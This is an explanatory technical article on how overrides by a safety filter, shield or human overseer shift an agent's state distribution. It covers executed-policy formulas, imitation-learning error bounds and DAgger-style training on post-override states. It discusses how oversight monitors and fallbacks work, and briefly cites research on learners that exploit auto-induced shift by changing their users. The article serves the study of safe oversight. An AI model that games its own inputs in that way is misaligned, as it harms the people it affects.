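# Distribution shift created when an overseer overrides an agent's actions

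## What changes when an overseer overrides an agent's action?

Automated agents often work under an overseer: a person, a program or another model that watches what the agent is about to do and can stop the action or replace it. For example, a safety driver grabs the wheel of a test car, or a filter between a robot's controller and its motors replaces a fast reach with a slower one. An override is any step at which the action carried out differs from the one the agent proposed.

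When an overseer overrides an agent's action, the agent has to continue from a different situation than the one its own action would have led to. If its training didn't include similar situations, the agent's next choice may be poor, even when the override was correct.

### States, policies and covariate shift

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the world is in a state s, which for a robot arm might be the positions of its joints and of nearby objects. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability that it chooses action a in state s. The world then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on s and a, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. An episode is one run from a starting state to the end of the task or a time limit.

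A policy's state distribution describes how often the policy reaches each state over many runs. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the probability of being in state s, averaged over every step from 1 to the last step, T. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) uses a version for endless episodes that gives later steps less and less weight. Under either definition, the distribution depends on both the policy and the world, so a change in either can alter it.

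Covariate shift occurs when the inputs a model meets in use are distributed differently from those it learned from, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) expresses this as a change in p(x) with p(y|x) unchanged. For example, there may be more fog than the designers planned for, but a pedestrian in fog is still a pedestrian. For a policy, the inputs are states and the answers are good actions.

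An agent's own actions can cause covariate shift. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes how a cloned policy can reach states that the expert rarely or never visited, where it is likely to choose worse actions. Spencer and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that learned from recordings that the previous action almost always predicts the current one. After braking once by mistake, the car keeps braking because its previous action was to brake. An override can start the same process even when the agent has made no mistake, because the overseer supplies the first unfamiliar action.

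### The forms an override takes

Control engineers call an automatic overseer a safety filter, and reinforcement learning researchers call it a shield. In *The Safety Filter*, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) found that many seemingly different designs share one structure, which later work describes as three parts. A monitor evaluates the proposed action, a fallback policy supplies a safer one, and an intervention scheme determines how the two combine. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) uses this division for physical systems, and *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) applies it to generative-AI agents, with a recovery action in place of a plain refusal.

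The simplest override is a block, in which the overseer stops the agent's proposed action without replacing it. Doing nothing is still an action that affects the next state. For example, if the overseer blocks a car's steering command, the car keeps rolling.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the most common automatic methods into replacement, projection and masking. Replacement discards an unsafe proposal and executes either a random safe action or the output of a failsafe controller. Projection executes the safe action nearest to the proposal, by some measure of distance. Masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. Each method changes the system's behaviour differently. Projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so the system executes edge actions far more often than the policy alone would. Replacement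 with a failsafe controller similarly makes the controller's usual outputs more frequent.

A takeover lasts longer than one step. *RoboRecover* (2026), a benchmark for robots that have gone off course, includes an intervention in which a learned correction policy takes control for 30 steps and then returns it. Termination ends the episode. In the emergency stop that Pronovost and colleagues analyse, the agent's action is executed and the environment changes before the stop takes effect, so the stop only prevents later steps and doesn't replace the action.

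### The executed policy and its states

Suppose the monitor flags proposed action a in state s with probability m(s,a). A fixed rule has only the values 0 and 1; a human overseer who misses things has values in between. When the monitor flags a proposal, the fallback picks an action with probabilities f(a|s). The policy that acts on the world, the executed policy E, is then

E(a|s) = π(a|s) (1 − m(s,a)) + f(a|s) Σ_b π(b|s) m(s,b)

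The first term covers cases where the agent proposes a and the monitor lets it through. The second covers cases where the agent proposes any action b, the monitor flags it, and the fallback picks a. The sum over b is the total probability of a flag in state s.

Suppose a forklift's policy in a certain state is to advance with probability 0.8 and wait with probability 0.2. The monitor flags half of the advances, and the fallback replaces each flagged advance with a reverse. The forklift now advances with probability 0.4, waits with probability 0.2 and reverses with probability 0.4, although its own policy never reverses in this state.

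The other forms need small adjustments. Masking fits the formula exactly if the fallback is the agent's own policy restricted to unflagged actions and rescaled to sum to one. Each allowed action then has probability π(a|s)/(1 − M), where M is the chance of a flag, and this is the masking rule. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, add a default policy for states where every action is flagged. Projection needs a fallback that depends on the proposed action b, f(a|s,b), so the fallback moves inside the sum. A takeover needs a state description that also records who is in control. A real person may not fit any function m(s,a), because people react late. Pronovost and colleagues use such a function for their theory but include delayed interventions in their experiments.

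What happens to the states follows from one more line. If ρ(s) is the probability of being in state s now, and P(s′|s,a) is the world's rule for moving to s′, the probability of s′ at the next step is

ρ′(s′) = Σ_s ρ(s) Σ_a E(a|s) P(s′|s,a)

The same equation holds for the unsupervised agent, with π in place of E. Supervised and unsupervised runs have the same starting states and the same P, so their distributions are identical until the first override and can differ afterward. They may continue to differ even if the overseer never intervenes again, because the agent is now choosing actions from a different state. There is no shift only in special cases, such as when the agent never proposes anything the monitor would flag, or when the fallback leads to the same next states as the proposal would have.

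### A shift with no change in the world

An override leaves P unchanged, unlike fog, worn tyres or a new factory layout, so a check for changed conditions would find nothing wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) reviews the same distinction for predictive models. Its example of an exogenous shift is an ageing population, which changes a hospital's data whether or not the hospital runs a model. Its endogenous example is a triage system that alters when patients arrive but not how symptoms relate to illness. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. The paper focuses on learners that exploit this, such as a recommender that improves its score by changing its users. An override needs no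 such incentive, and the change comes from the overseer, but the shift is still auto-induced if agent and overseer are treated as one system.

Which component an override changes depends on whether the overseer counts as part of the agent. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) traces every shift to one or more of five components: starting states, observations, policy implementation, the world's dynamics and rewards. If the overseer is part of the agent, an override looks like a change in policy implementation, although the paper's own examples of that are things like lower numerical precision and different hardware. If the overseer is part of the world, an override looks like a change in dynamics, because the agent chose "advance" and the forklift went backwards. The agent ends up in the same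 states under either description. Wibowo and colleagues also found that none of the studies they mapped had tested a policy-implementation shift, so a policy that has done well in robustness tests may never have been tested for this kind of shift.

Experiments with robot arms show the effect fairly directly. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) trained robot arms on human demonstrations recorded without any safety mechanism, then compared two filters on a task in which the arm sorts blocks while a person reaches into the same space. One filter steered the arm away from the person using a control barrier function, a formula that turns a limit on where the arm may be into a limit on each movement. The other braked the arm along the path the policy had already planned. The robot finished the task in 43% of runs with the steering filter and 80%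 with the braking filter. With no filter it finished in 77%, but broke the safety limit in every run. Plots of the arm's path show that the steering filter pushed it outside the region the demonstrations covered, and the arm often did not recover. The braking filter delayed the arm but kept it on the planned path.

Even braking can put a policy in a situation it wasn't trained on. Römer and colleagues avoided this by leaving velocity out of what the robot policies observed, because otherwise a slow or stopped arm would have been an unfamiliar input. Whether an override creates a new state therefore depends partly on what the policy observes.

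However, lower success under an overseer does not prove covariate shift, because the overseer may simply be blocking the task. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested a shield on two models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Average success over ten tasks fell from 66.0% to 49.1% for one model and from 47.5% to 44.9% for the other. They suggest that repeated overrides may push the robot into unfamiliar states. But in the failure they show in detail, the target was an onion among bottles that the shield was protecting. The policy kept reaching for the onion and the shield kept pulling the gripper away until time ran out. This would have stopped even a policy trained on all of those states. The comparison by Römer and colleagues is better evidence of covariate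 shift because it includes a filter that kept the arm both safe and in familiar states, and success held up under that filter.

The smallest change to an agent's action may not be the best override. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared several fallbacks with the monitor held fixed. Retreating from the hazard preserved much more task success than holding still, while two minimal-change fallbacks left considerably more danger and brought no measurable gain in success. A small correction can leave the robot right beside the limit it was about to cross. The shift depends on how close the robot stays to familiar states, which an action close to the proposed one does not guarantee.

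### Two models meet the new states

The policy has to act in post-override states (the states an override leads to), and the monitor has to judge those states. A system can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at the other.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) distinguishes a filter's operational design domain, the conditions under which its assumptions hold, from a policy's competence domain, the conditions its training prepared it for. The two need not coincide. In simulated car races, a policy trained on gentle corners crashed in 45 of 60 laps on tracks with sharp ones, but in none when it had a filter whose model of the car was accurate. These tracks were outside the policy's competence domain but within the filter's operational design domain. Borquez and Fisac then made the track more slippery without updating the filter, and the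 car crashed in 10 of 60 laps under the more permissive of two fixed settings. New tracks and lower friction, rather than overrides, caused these shifts, but the same two domains apply to a state that an override creates.

Some monitors meet the second demand easily. Whatever the policy proposes, a filter with a mathematical certificate guarantees safety from every state in its safe set, including those its own fallback leads to, as long as its model of the world is right. The guarantee covers only safety, so a robot can be safe after an override but unable to continue its task. A learned monitor has no such guarantee. If its makers trained it on logs of the agent running unsupervised, those logs contain no post-override states, so its verdicts on those states are extrapolations.

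Timing matters for the same reason. Shperberg and colleagues note that a shield can operate during training or only once a fully trained policy is deployed. If it operates during training, the training data come from the executed policy E and include post-override states. If it is added only at deployment, the training data come from π or from an expert whom nobody overrode, so the agent may not encounter an override until it is deployed.

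An override can also reduce the shift if a suitable fallback returns the agent to states that the training data cover. In *Back to the Manifold*, Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022) built a recovery policy that estimates how densely the training data cover the current state and steers a robot towards better-covered ones. The robot then completed tasks at which behaviour cloning alone failed. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave human operators a similar rule for collecting training data. An operator who takes over first moves the robot back to a familiar state, then shows it how to finish the current part of the task. The episode ends there, because later parts would otherwise begin from states produced by a mixture of robot and human actions.

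### An illustration with two states

The time an agent spends in post-override states depends on how often overrides happen and how long their effects last. Consider a hypothetical agent with only two states, normal and post-override. At each step in the normal state, the overseer overrides the agent with probability 0.02. An override moves the agent to the post-override state, from which it returns to normal with probability q per step.

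The overseer leaves 98% of the actions in the normal state alone, so the chance of getting through 100 steps with no override is 0.98^100, or about 13%. About 87% of 100-step episodes therefore contain at least one override.

In the long run, moves into the post-override state must balance moves out of it. If p is the share of time spent there, then 0.02(1 − p) = qp, which gives

p = 0.02 / (0.02 + q)

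With q at 0.5, a visit to the post-override state lasts two steps on average and p is 3.8%. With q at 0.05, a visit lasts twenty steps on average and p is 28.6%. The overseer behaves the same way in the normal state in both cases. The larger share builds up quickly. With q at 0.05, an agent that starts in the normal state has a 15% chance of being in the post-override state after ten steps and a 28% chance after fifty. The post-override state never appears in records of the same agent running without an overseer.

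The share of time the agent spends in unfamiliar states depends only on the ratio of the override rate to q, so halving the override rate or doubling q lowers it from 28.6% to 16.7%. A designer can raise q with a fallback that leads back to familiar states. A policy that performs poorly after an override lowers q, as does a monitor that keeps raising alarms in unfamiliar states. The harm from time in unfamiliar states depends on how many mistakes the agent makes before it returns.

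## How much can one departure from the training states cost?

The most precise answers come from the theory of imitation learning, in which a policy learns by copying an expert. When the policy makes a mistake and reaches a state that its training data did not cover, it can, at worst, get every remaining step wrong. If it can recover, the mistake affects only a few steps. The same reasoning applies when an overseer forces the agent into such a state, except that making the agent more accurate reduces its mistakes but not necessarily the number of overrides.

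### Why the cost can grow with the square of the task's length

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let J(π) be the expected total cost of a run under policy π, and let π* be the expert's policy. Behaviour cloning produces a policy π that disagrees with the expert on an average fraction ε of the steps in the expert's own runs. In ordinary supervised learning, such as sorting T unrelated photographs, an error rate of ε leads to about Tε errors. A cloned policy can do much worse. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of T:

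J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The derivation compares the expert and the cloned policy when both start from the same state and face the same random outcomes. As long as they choose the same actions, they reach the same states and incur the same costs. Let ε_i be the probability that the cloned policy disagrees with the expert at step i of the expert's run. These probabilities average ε, so they add up to Tε.

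The cloned policy's first mistake must happen in a state that the expert also reached, because the two runs were identical until then. The probability of a mistake by step t is therefore at most ε_1 + … + ε_t. After the first mistake, ε gives no information about how the policy behaves, so the proof assumes the worst: an extra cost of 1 at every step. Adding up the steps gives

J(π) − J(π*) ≤ Σ_t (ε_1 + … + ε_t) = Σ_i (T − i + 1) ε_i ≤ T · Tε = T²ε

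The expression with (T − i + 1) multiplies the chance of a mistake at step i by the number of steps it can spoil. The bound has two factors of T, one for the number of steps where a mistake can happen and one for the number of steps each mistake can spoil. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 10. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, the expression gives 5.05. By comparison, sorting 100 unrelated photographs at that error rate would produce 0.1 errors on average.

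The lectures *Behavioral Cloning* (Sokolov, 2018) and *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024) give an example that essentially reaches the bound. The example has a start state, a good state with a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state with no reward. In the start state, action a1 leads to the good state and action a2 to the bad one. The expert chooses a1, then stays in the good state by choosing a2, and earns T − 1 in total. The cloned policy chooses a2 in the start state with probability Tε, and always chooses a2 in the other states.

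On the expert's runs, the cloned policy can go wrong only at the first of T steps. It does so with probability Tε, so its average error per step is Tε/T = ε. After a wrong first step, it stays in the bad state until the end, so its expected loss is Tε(T − 1). With the same numbers as before, it has a 10% chance of a wrong start and loses 9.9 of the expert's 99 points on average. It chooses wrongly every time in the bad state, but its measured error rate is 0.1% because the expert's runs never include that state.

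A policy can also keep repeating an error because it relies on its own earlier output. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a program that predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. It is trained on the correct previous item but has to use its own last prediction when it runs. In Sokolov's version with two possible labels, one wrong prediction leads to more wrong ones until a second error flips the output back. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 4.7 errors. The self-driving car that kept braking because it had just braked has the same problem.

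Testing on more of the expert's recordings would not reveal the problem. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter in a draft textbook, describes a cloned policy for a driving game whose error on held-out recordings was close to its training error. The car still left the track three or four times a lap, and more recordings of the same kind did not fix this. The chapter also points out that T need not be the literal number of decisions, because the damage depends on how long one mistake can keep affecting the run. In a task of 10,000 steps where the effects of any mistake wear off within 50, a mistake can do at most 50 steps' worth of damage.

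### How recovery limits the cost

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell turned this into a second bound. It accompanies DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, a training procedure that asks the expert what to do in states the learner itself has reached. The bound depends on a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. If Q*(s,a) is the expected cost of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert finish, the condition is

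Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,π*(s)) ≤ u

for every action and every state the learner reaches. If the learner disagrees with the expert on an average fraction ε of the steps in its own runs, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

The proof uses a chain of mixed runs in which the learner controls the first t steps and the expert the rest, from t = 0, where the expert does everything, to t = T, where the learner does. Two neighbouring runs differ only in who chooses a single action, in a state the learner reached on its own, and the expert finishes both. Their expected costs are equal if the learner and expert agree on that action, and differ by at most u if they disagree. There are T such comparisons, and the chance of disagreement averages ε, so the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most uTε.

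With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, the bound is 0.5. However, this ε is the error rate on the learner's states, whereas the quadratic bound uses the error rate on the expert's states. In the three-state example, suppose a1 leads from the bad state to the good one, so that an expert who took over would lose only one step's reward for each wrong action, and u = 1. The cloned policy never learned to recover, so in one run in ten it spends nearly every step in the bad state, choosing wrongly each time. Its error rate on its own states is therefore 10%, a hundred times the rate on the expert's states, and the linear bound is 1 × 100 × 0.1 = 10, the same as the quadratic bound.

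The linear bound therefore helps only if training reduces the error on the learner's own states. Ross and colleagues show that after a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT, at least one of the policies DAgger has produced has a total cost of at most J(π*) + uTε_N plus a constant. Here ε_N is the lowest average error any single available policy could have achieved on the states DAgger visited. If no available policy can copy the expert on those states, ε_N is large and the guarantee is weak.

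It also matters whether u is small. A driver who drifts towards the edge of a lane can steer back within seconds, so u stays the same however long the journey is. If a robot drops the only glass it was supposed to deliver, u can be as large as the rest of the task. Ross and colleagues identify a favourable case, in which the influence of the starting state decays exponentially at rate δ while the expert is in control. Then u is of order 1/(1 − e^(−δ)), or about 10 if δ = 0.1. Spencer and colleagues caution that recovery in one step is often a very strong requirement.

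Without such a condition, querying the expert may not remove the quadratic growth. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites a 2020 result that, with finitely many states, the growth is unavoidable in the worst case even when the learner can query the expert. This is consistent with the linear bound because the worst cases include tasks where u is about as large as T.

### When the length of the run stops mattering

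For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument against behaviour cloning. Foster, Block and Misra then showed in 2024 that the dependence on T can disappear. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, restate the result and its conditions. The learner picks a policy from a set Π that contains the expert's own policy. It minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that a policy gives to the expert's recorded actions, summed over whole runs. The total reward of any run lies between 0 and R. If the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always chooses the same action in the same state at a given step, then with high probability n recorded runs bring the expected loss down to the order of

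R · log|Π| / n

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. T does not appear.

This does not contradict the quadratic bound, which assumes a given error rate ε and does not specify how many recordings are needed to reach it. T²ε is T times Tε, and Tε is an upper limit on the chance of a mistake anywhere in the run. Foster and colleagues showed that training with log loss can reduce that chance for the whole run at a rate of about log|Π|/n. For a fixed set of policies Π and a fixed number of recordings n, the error per step then shrinks as runs get longer.

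In the three-state example, suppose the learner has 100 recordings, all of which begin with a1. A policy that chooses a2 at the start 10% of the time would produce 100 such openings with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. The expert's policy produces them with certainty. Log loss therefore strongly favours the expert's policy over the flawed policy that reached the quadratic bound.

The result can still depend on the length of the task, T, through its other terms. If every step can earn a reward of 1, R is as large as T. If the learner must pick a separate rule for each step from N options, there are N^T possible policies, so log|Π| equals T log N. The result is strongest when the learner uses the same rule at every step and the only reward comes at the end, as when a language model solves a mathematics problem and the answer is either right or wrong.

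Later work relaxed the other conditions one at a time. Sriraman and colleagues considered a noisy expert, who follows a good policy π* with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise acts according to some other distribution ν:

(1 − η) π*(a|s) + η ν(a|s)

This is also the executed policy of an agent whose overseer, with probability η, replaces its action with one drawn from ν. The learner sees only the executed actions and must match the good policy without the noise. If it has only recordings, the number of runs it needs can grow exponentially with T once η exceeds roughly 1/T. Noise-free runs quickly become rare, and at η = 0.05 they make up only 0.6% of 100-step runs. If the learner can instead ask the noisy expert about states in its own runs, the number of rounds grows only with the square of T, at least when η and ν are known.

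They tested this on adding 31 numbers modulo 7, with the expert corrupted at a rate of 20%, and on school mathematics problems, with a teacher model set to produce very random answers. In both, their interactive method clearly beat cloning when the expert was noisy and roughly matched it when the expert was clean. For overseen agents, the theorem suggests a risk in training on logs that mix the agent's choices with the overseer's without marking which is which. However, real overrides are not random, and a log that marked them would give the learner more information than the theorem assumes.

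The condition that Π contains the expert's policy also matters. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, studied learners too simple to copy the expert exactly. Their method queries the expert along the learner's own runs and needs only a model that can represent the expert's value function, the expected future reward of each action. They proved that a learner with only recordings of the expert cannot in general exploit this easier condition. In simulated control tasks with an expert network 64 units wide, their method beat cloning and DAgger by the most when the learner's network was much narrower.

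Even when the expert is noiseless and the learner can represent its policy, the ranking of DAgger and cloning depends on how one measures the data they use. *A Note on Sample Complexity of Interactive Imitation Learning with Log Loss* (2024) shows that a version of DAgger that asks for one label per round outperforms cloning when the measure is the number of labelled states, since cloning uses full recordings of the expert, which require a label at every step.

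### When small errors grow exponentially

These results mostly treat an action as either matching the expert's or not. But a steering angle is a real number, which a learned policy will almost never reproduce exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can use n examples to estimate a function with limited slope to within about 1/n and still never match it exactly. In that case ε = 1, and the quadratic bound allows an extra cost of T². The bound is still true but uninformative, because a run can cost at most T. The result by Foster and colleagues has the same problem, because its measure of distance treats two slightly different deterministic actions as entirely different.

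The natural alternative is to measure how far the learner's action is from the expert's. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that this distance can be tiny on the expert's runs and still lead to large errors when the learner is in control. They assumed a world in which disturbances fade. For two runs with states x and x′ and actions a and a′, their stability condition is

‖x_(t+1) − x′_(t+1)‖ ≤ Cρ^t ‖x_1 − x′_1‖ + Σ_(k≤t) Cρ^(t−k) ‖a_k − a′_k‖

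with C at least 1 and ρ between 0 and 1. The effect of a different starting point or a different action shrinks by a factor of ρ at each step. They required this both of the world on its own and of the world with the expert in control.

Even so, they constructed a family of problems in which a learner can reach an error of order ε_n on the expert's states, where ε_n falls as the number of recordings n rises, but must on some problem in the family incur an execution cost of at least

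C₂ · min(1.05^T ε_n, 1/(ML²))

C₂ is a constant, and L and M limit how sharply the learner's action can change with the state. For T = 100, 1.05^T is about 131. The cost cannot grow forever, so exponential growth mainly means that a negligible error soon becomes serious. At 5% growth per step, an error of one millionth reaches 1 after about 283 steps.

In the proof, the learner faces two possible worlds, each with its own expert, and has too little data to tell them apart. Each expert keeps its own world stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both worlds but would not imitate either expert. Any policy of the permitted kind that copies the recordings well therefore risks amplifying its own errors in one of the worlds. This means the learner can be unstable even in a stable world with a stable expert.

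The theorem covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state alone, with any added randomness independent of the state. If the world can be unstable, the same authors show that no method that learns only from the expert's runs avoids exponential growth in the worst case. But they prove that plain cloning works if the expert is smooth and keeps the world stable, and its runs are spread out enough around their usual path.

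Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, found two practical ways to limit the growth of errors. In a stable world, the policy can predict a block of actions and carry them out without observing the state in between, which gives disturbances time to fade before the policy reacts to them. If the world is stable only under the expert's control, the people collecting data can add random noise to the expert's actions, so the recordings include small departures and the expert's responses to them. Zhang and colleagues describe stability as the continuous counterpart of recoverability. Stability plays the same role here as a small u in the linear bound.

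Action blocks may help because the policy acts on older information, rather than because it makes fewer decisions. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a setting in which errors can grow as 2^T for a policy that sees only the current state, and bounds the growth at order (k + 1)^(T/k) for blocks of k actions. With T = 100 and k = 10, that is about 26 billion instead of 10^30, still far too large to be a useful guarantee. In this analysis, a policy that chooses a single action at every step, but bases it on an earlier state, achieves the same reduction.

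Two other papers address how far one can trust a low training error. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) studies rounding actions to a grid, which makes exact matches possible again. In its setting, learning from recordings alone has a worst-case cost at least of order T times the sum of the statistical error and the rounding error. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, analysed the low-level controllers that turn a robot policy's commands into motion. Stiff, lightly damped controllers amplified the policy's errors more than soft, heavily damped ones, so a policy with lower validation error could still be more likely to fail.

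### A departure that the overseer forces

The following calculation, which is an illustration and not a published theorem, applies the same reasoning to overrides. It compares an agent's runs with and without an overseer. The agent works for T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each, and the overseer overrides it with probability at most p at every step.

The two runs are identical until the first override. If an override at step t can spoil all the steps that remain, it costs at most T − t, and the expected loss is at most

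p[(T − 1) + (T − 2) + … + 0] = pT(T − 1)/2, or about pT²/2

Suppose instead that one override can add at most u to the total cost if the agent then acts alone. The chain of mixed runs used for the linear bound also works here, with the overseen agent as the learner and the agent alone as the expert. Neighbouring runs differ by at most one override, so the expected loss is at most upT.

With T = 100, p = 0.005 and u = 5, the bounds are 25 and 2.5. The overseer is equally active in both cases, averaging at most half an override per run, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from how well the agent recovers. Doubling the task length raises the bounds to 100 and 5.

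The larger figure is somewhat pessimistic even under its own assumptions, because it counts a spoiled step more than once if several overrides precede it. If the overseer intervenes with probability exactly 0.005 and the first override spoils every later step, the expected loss is about 21. Neither bound is a forecast. The braking filter that Römer and colleagues tested intervened without reducing the robot's success, and an override that prevents a collision can lower the total loss, a benefit the bounds leave out.

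In the earlier two-state illustration, an agent in the post-override state returned to normal with probability q per step, so a visit lasted 1/q steps on average. If each step costs at most 1, u is at most 1/q. With u = 1/q, p = 0.005 and T = 100, the bound uTp is 10 for q = 0.05 and 1 for q = 0.5.

The linear bound also requires the override rate to stay at or below p in the states that follow an override. If the monitor raises more alarms in unfamiliar states, p must be the higher rate. For an overseer that intervenes once in 200 steps during normal operation but once in 10 after an override, p must be 0.1, not 0.005. The quadratic bound is less restrictive here because it already counts everything after the first override as lost.

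### Why a low training error does not limit the damage

None of these calculations lets a developer infer u from the agent's error rate on its training states. In the three-state example, suppose a cloned agent always chooses a1 at the start and a2 in the good state, so its error on the expert's runs is zero. Suppose it has also learned to choose a2 in the bad state, a state that none of its recordings showed. If an overseer replaces a1 with a2 at the start in 10% of runs, the agent loses 9.9 points on average, the same as the flawed policy.

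More recordings of the expert would not help, because they would all show the same two states. This is the main difference between a forced departure and the agent's own mistakes. Under the conditions Foster and colleagues set out, more data make the agent's own departures rarer, and a policy that never leaves the familiar states never needs to recover. An overseer can still push that policy out of those states, and how often this happens does not depend on the policy's training error.

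A developer also cannot estimate u from the expert's losses. In the linear bound for imitation, the expert takes over after a wrong action, but after an override, control usually goes back to the agent. If a1 leads out of the bad state, an expert placed in that state loses one point, while the cloned agent loses all 99. Similarly, a skilled driver's ability to straighten a car after a sudden swerve is evidence that recovery is possible, but an agent trained only on driving in the centre of the lane may still be unable to recover.

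## How is a policy trained on the states that overrides create?

A developer can prepare an agent for overrides by collecting the states they lead to, recording what an expert would do in each one, and training the agent on these examples. DAgger, the procedure behind the linear bound, does something similar. Later methods differ from DAgger in who decides when the expert takes control and in which steps enter the training data, and both choices affect which post-override states the agent learns about.

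### The DAgger procedure

DAgger starts with an empty data set D and any initial policy π̂_1. Ross and colleagues then repeat five steps for rounds i = 1 to N:

1. Build a mixed policy, π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At each step, the expert π* chooses the executed action with probability β_i, and the learner π̂_i chooses it otherwise.
2. Run the mixed policy for whole episodes of T steps.
3. Record every visited state together with the action the expert would choose there, whoever actually acted.
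4. Add these pairs to D, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
5. Train the next learner, π̂_(i+1), on all of D by ordinary supervised learning.

After the last round, the developer keeps the learner that does best in validation.

The main difference from behaviour cloning is in the third step. If the learner steers a car onto the verge, the data set gains an image of the verge paired with the steering angle an expert would use there, rather than the angle the learner chose.

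The expert's share β_i usually starts at 1, so the first round is plain behaviour cloning. It then falls, for example by half each round. The simplest schedule drops it to 0 after the first round. The theory requires only that the average of β_i over all rounds approach zero. A schedule may keep the expert involved for a while because a poor early learner makes many mistakes and visits states that a better learner would never reach.

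Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game, adding one lap of about 1,000 labelled images to the training data each round. After 15 rounds, it had produced a policy that never fell off the track, while training on more expert laps did not improve behavioural cloning.

Their second game, Super Mario Bros., shows how an occasional expert action can improve the data. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before an obstacle, so its data had no examples of standing right against one, and a cloned policy got stuck there. The DAgger learner got stuck there too, but its data then included that position and the action that would free it. On stages about 4,250 long, halving the expert's share of the actions each round gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 for dropping the share to zero at once. The difference is small, but Ross and colleagues offer a plausible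 explanation. A learner acting alone fills the early data with the same stuck position, whereas an occasional expert action frees it and leads to a wider variety of states.

### Why these runs are also a record of overrides

The mixed policy has the same form as the noisy expert's policy in the previous section, so a DAgger run is also a run under an overseer that intervenes at random with probability β at each step. The learner is the agent, and the expert is the fallback. The override rate is at most β, because an intervention changes nothing when the expert's action matches the learner's proposal. If the log also includes the learner's proposals, it shows every override, the state where it happened and the states that followed, along with the expert's action in each state.

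Even a small expert share can change the states a great deal. In T steps, the chance that the expert never acts is (1 − β)^T, and in those runs the mixed policy behaves exactly like the learner alone. The largest possible gap between two state distributions, adding up the absolute differences over all states, is 2. The gap between mixed and learner-only runs is therefore at most

2(1 − (1 − β)^T) ≤ 2Tβ

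For T = 100 and β = 0.001, the first expression gives 0.19. For β = 0.01, it gives 1.27, while the simpler limit 2Tβ reaches 2, which is the largest possible distance and therefore no constraint. This is why Ross and colleagues lower β towards zero for a learner that will eventually act alone.

An agent that will always have an overseer needs data from the states that overrides create, but if β drops to zero and no overseer is present, the later rounds contain no overrides. The developer can instead run the learner under its real overseer and have the expert label every state that the pair reaches. Ross and colleagues did not study this case, but their argument still applies because it allows the state distribution to change in any way from round to round. The DAgger guarantee then applies to at least one learner paired with the overseer from its own round, but not to the same learner under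 a different overseer.

### Who decides when the expert acts

A random switch is an awkward way to share a steering wheel with a person, who may also give worse labels when the car doesn't respond to their steering. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, therefore let a human expert decide when to take control and when to return it. The name stands for Human-Gated DAgger. If g(s) is 1 when the person is in control and 0 otherwise, the data from a round are

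D_i = {(s, π*(s)) : g(s) = 1}

so the method stores no labels while the learner is driving. (The learner sees only part of the state, a detail the formula omits.)

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. They cloned an initial policy from 10,000 labelled steps and then ran five rounds of corrections, each adding about 2,000 labels. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or cloning. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the cloned policy left the road six times, the DAgger policy once and the HG-DAgger policy never. These counts come from only five obstacle layouts, and Kelly and colleagues treat them as a reason for more testing.

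Human gating requires someone to watch the agent constantly. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced SafeDAgger, which replaces that person with a learned gate. Without consulting the expert, a second network predicts whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a set threshold. If it predicts a large difference, the expert drives, and only those states receive labels.

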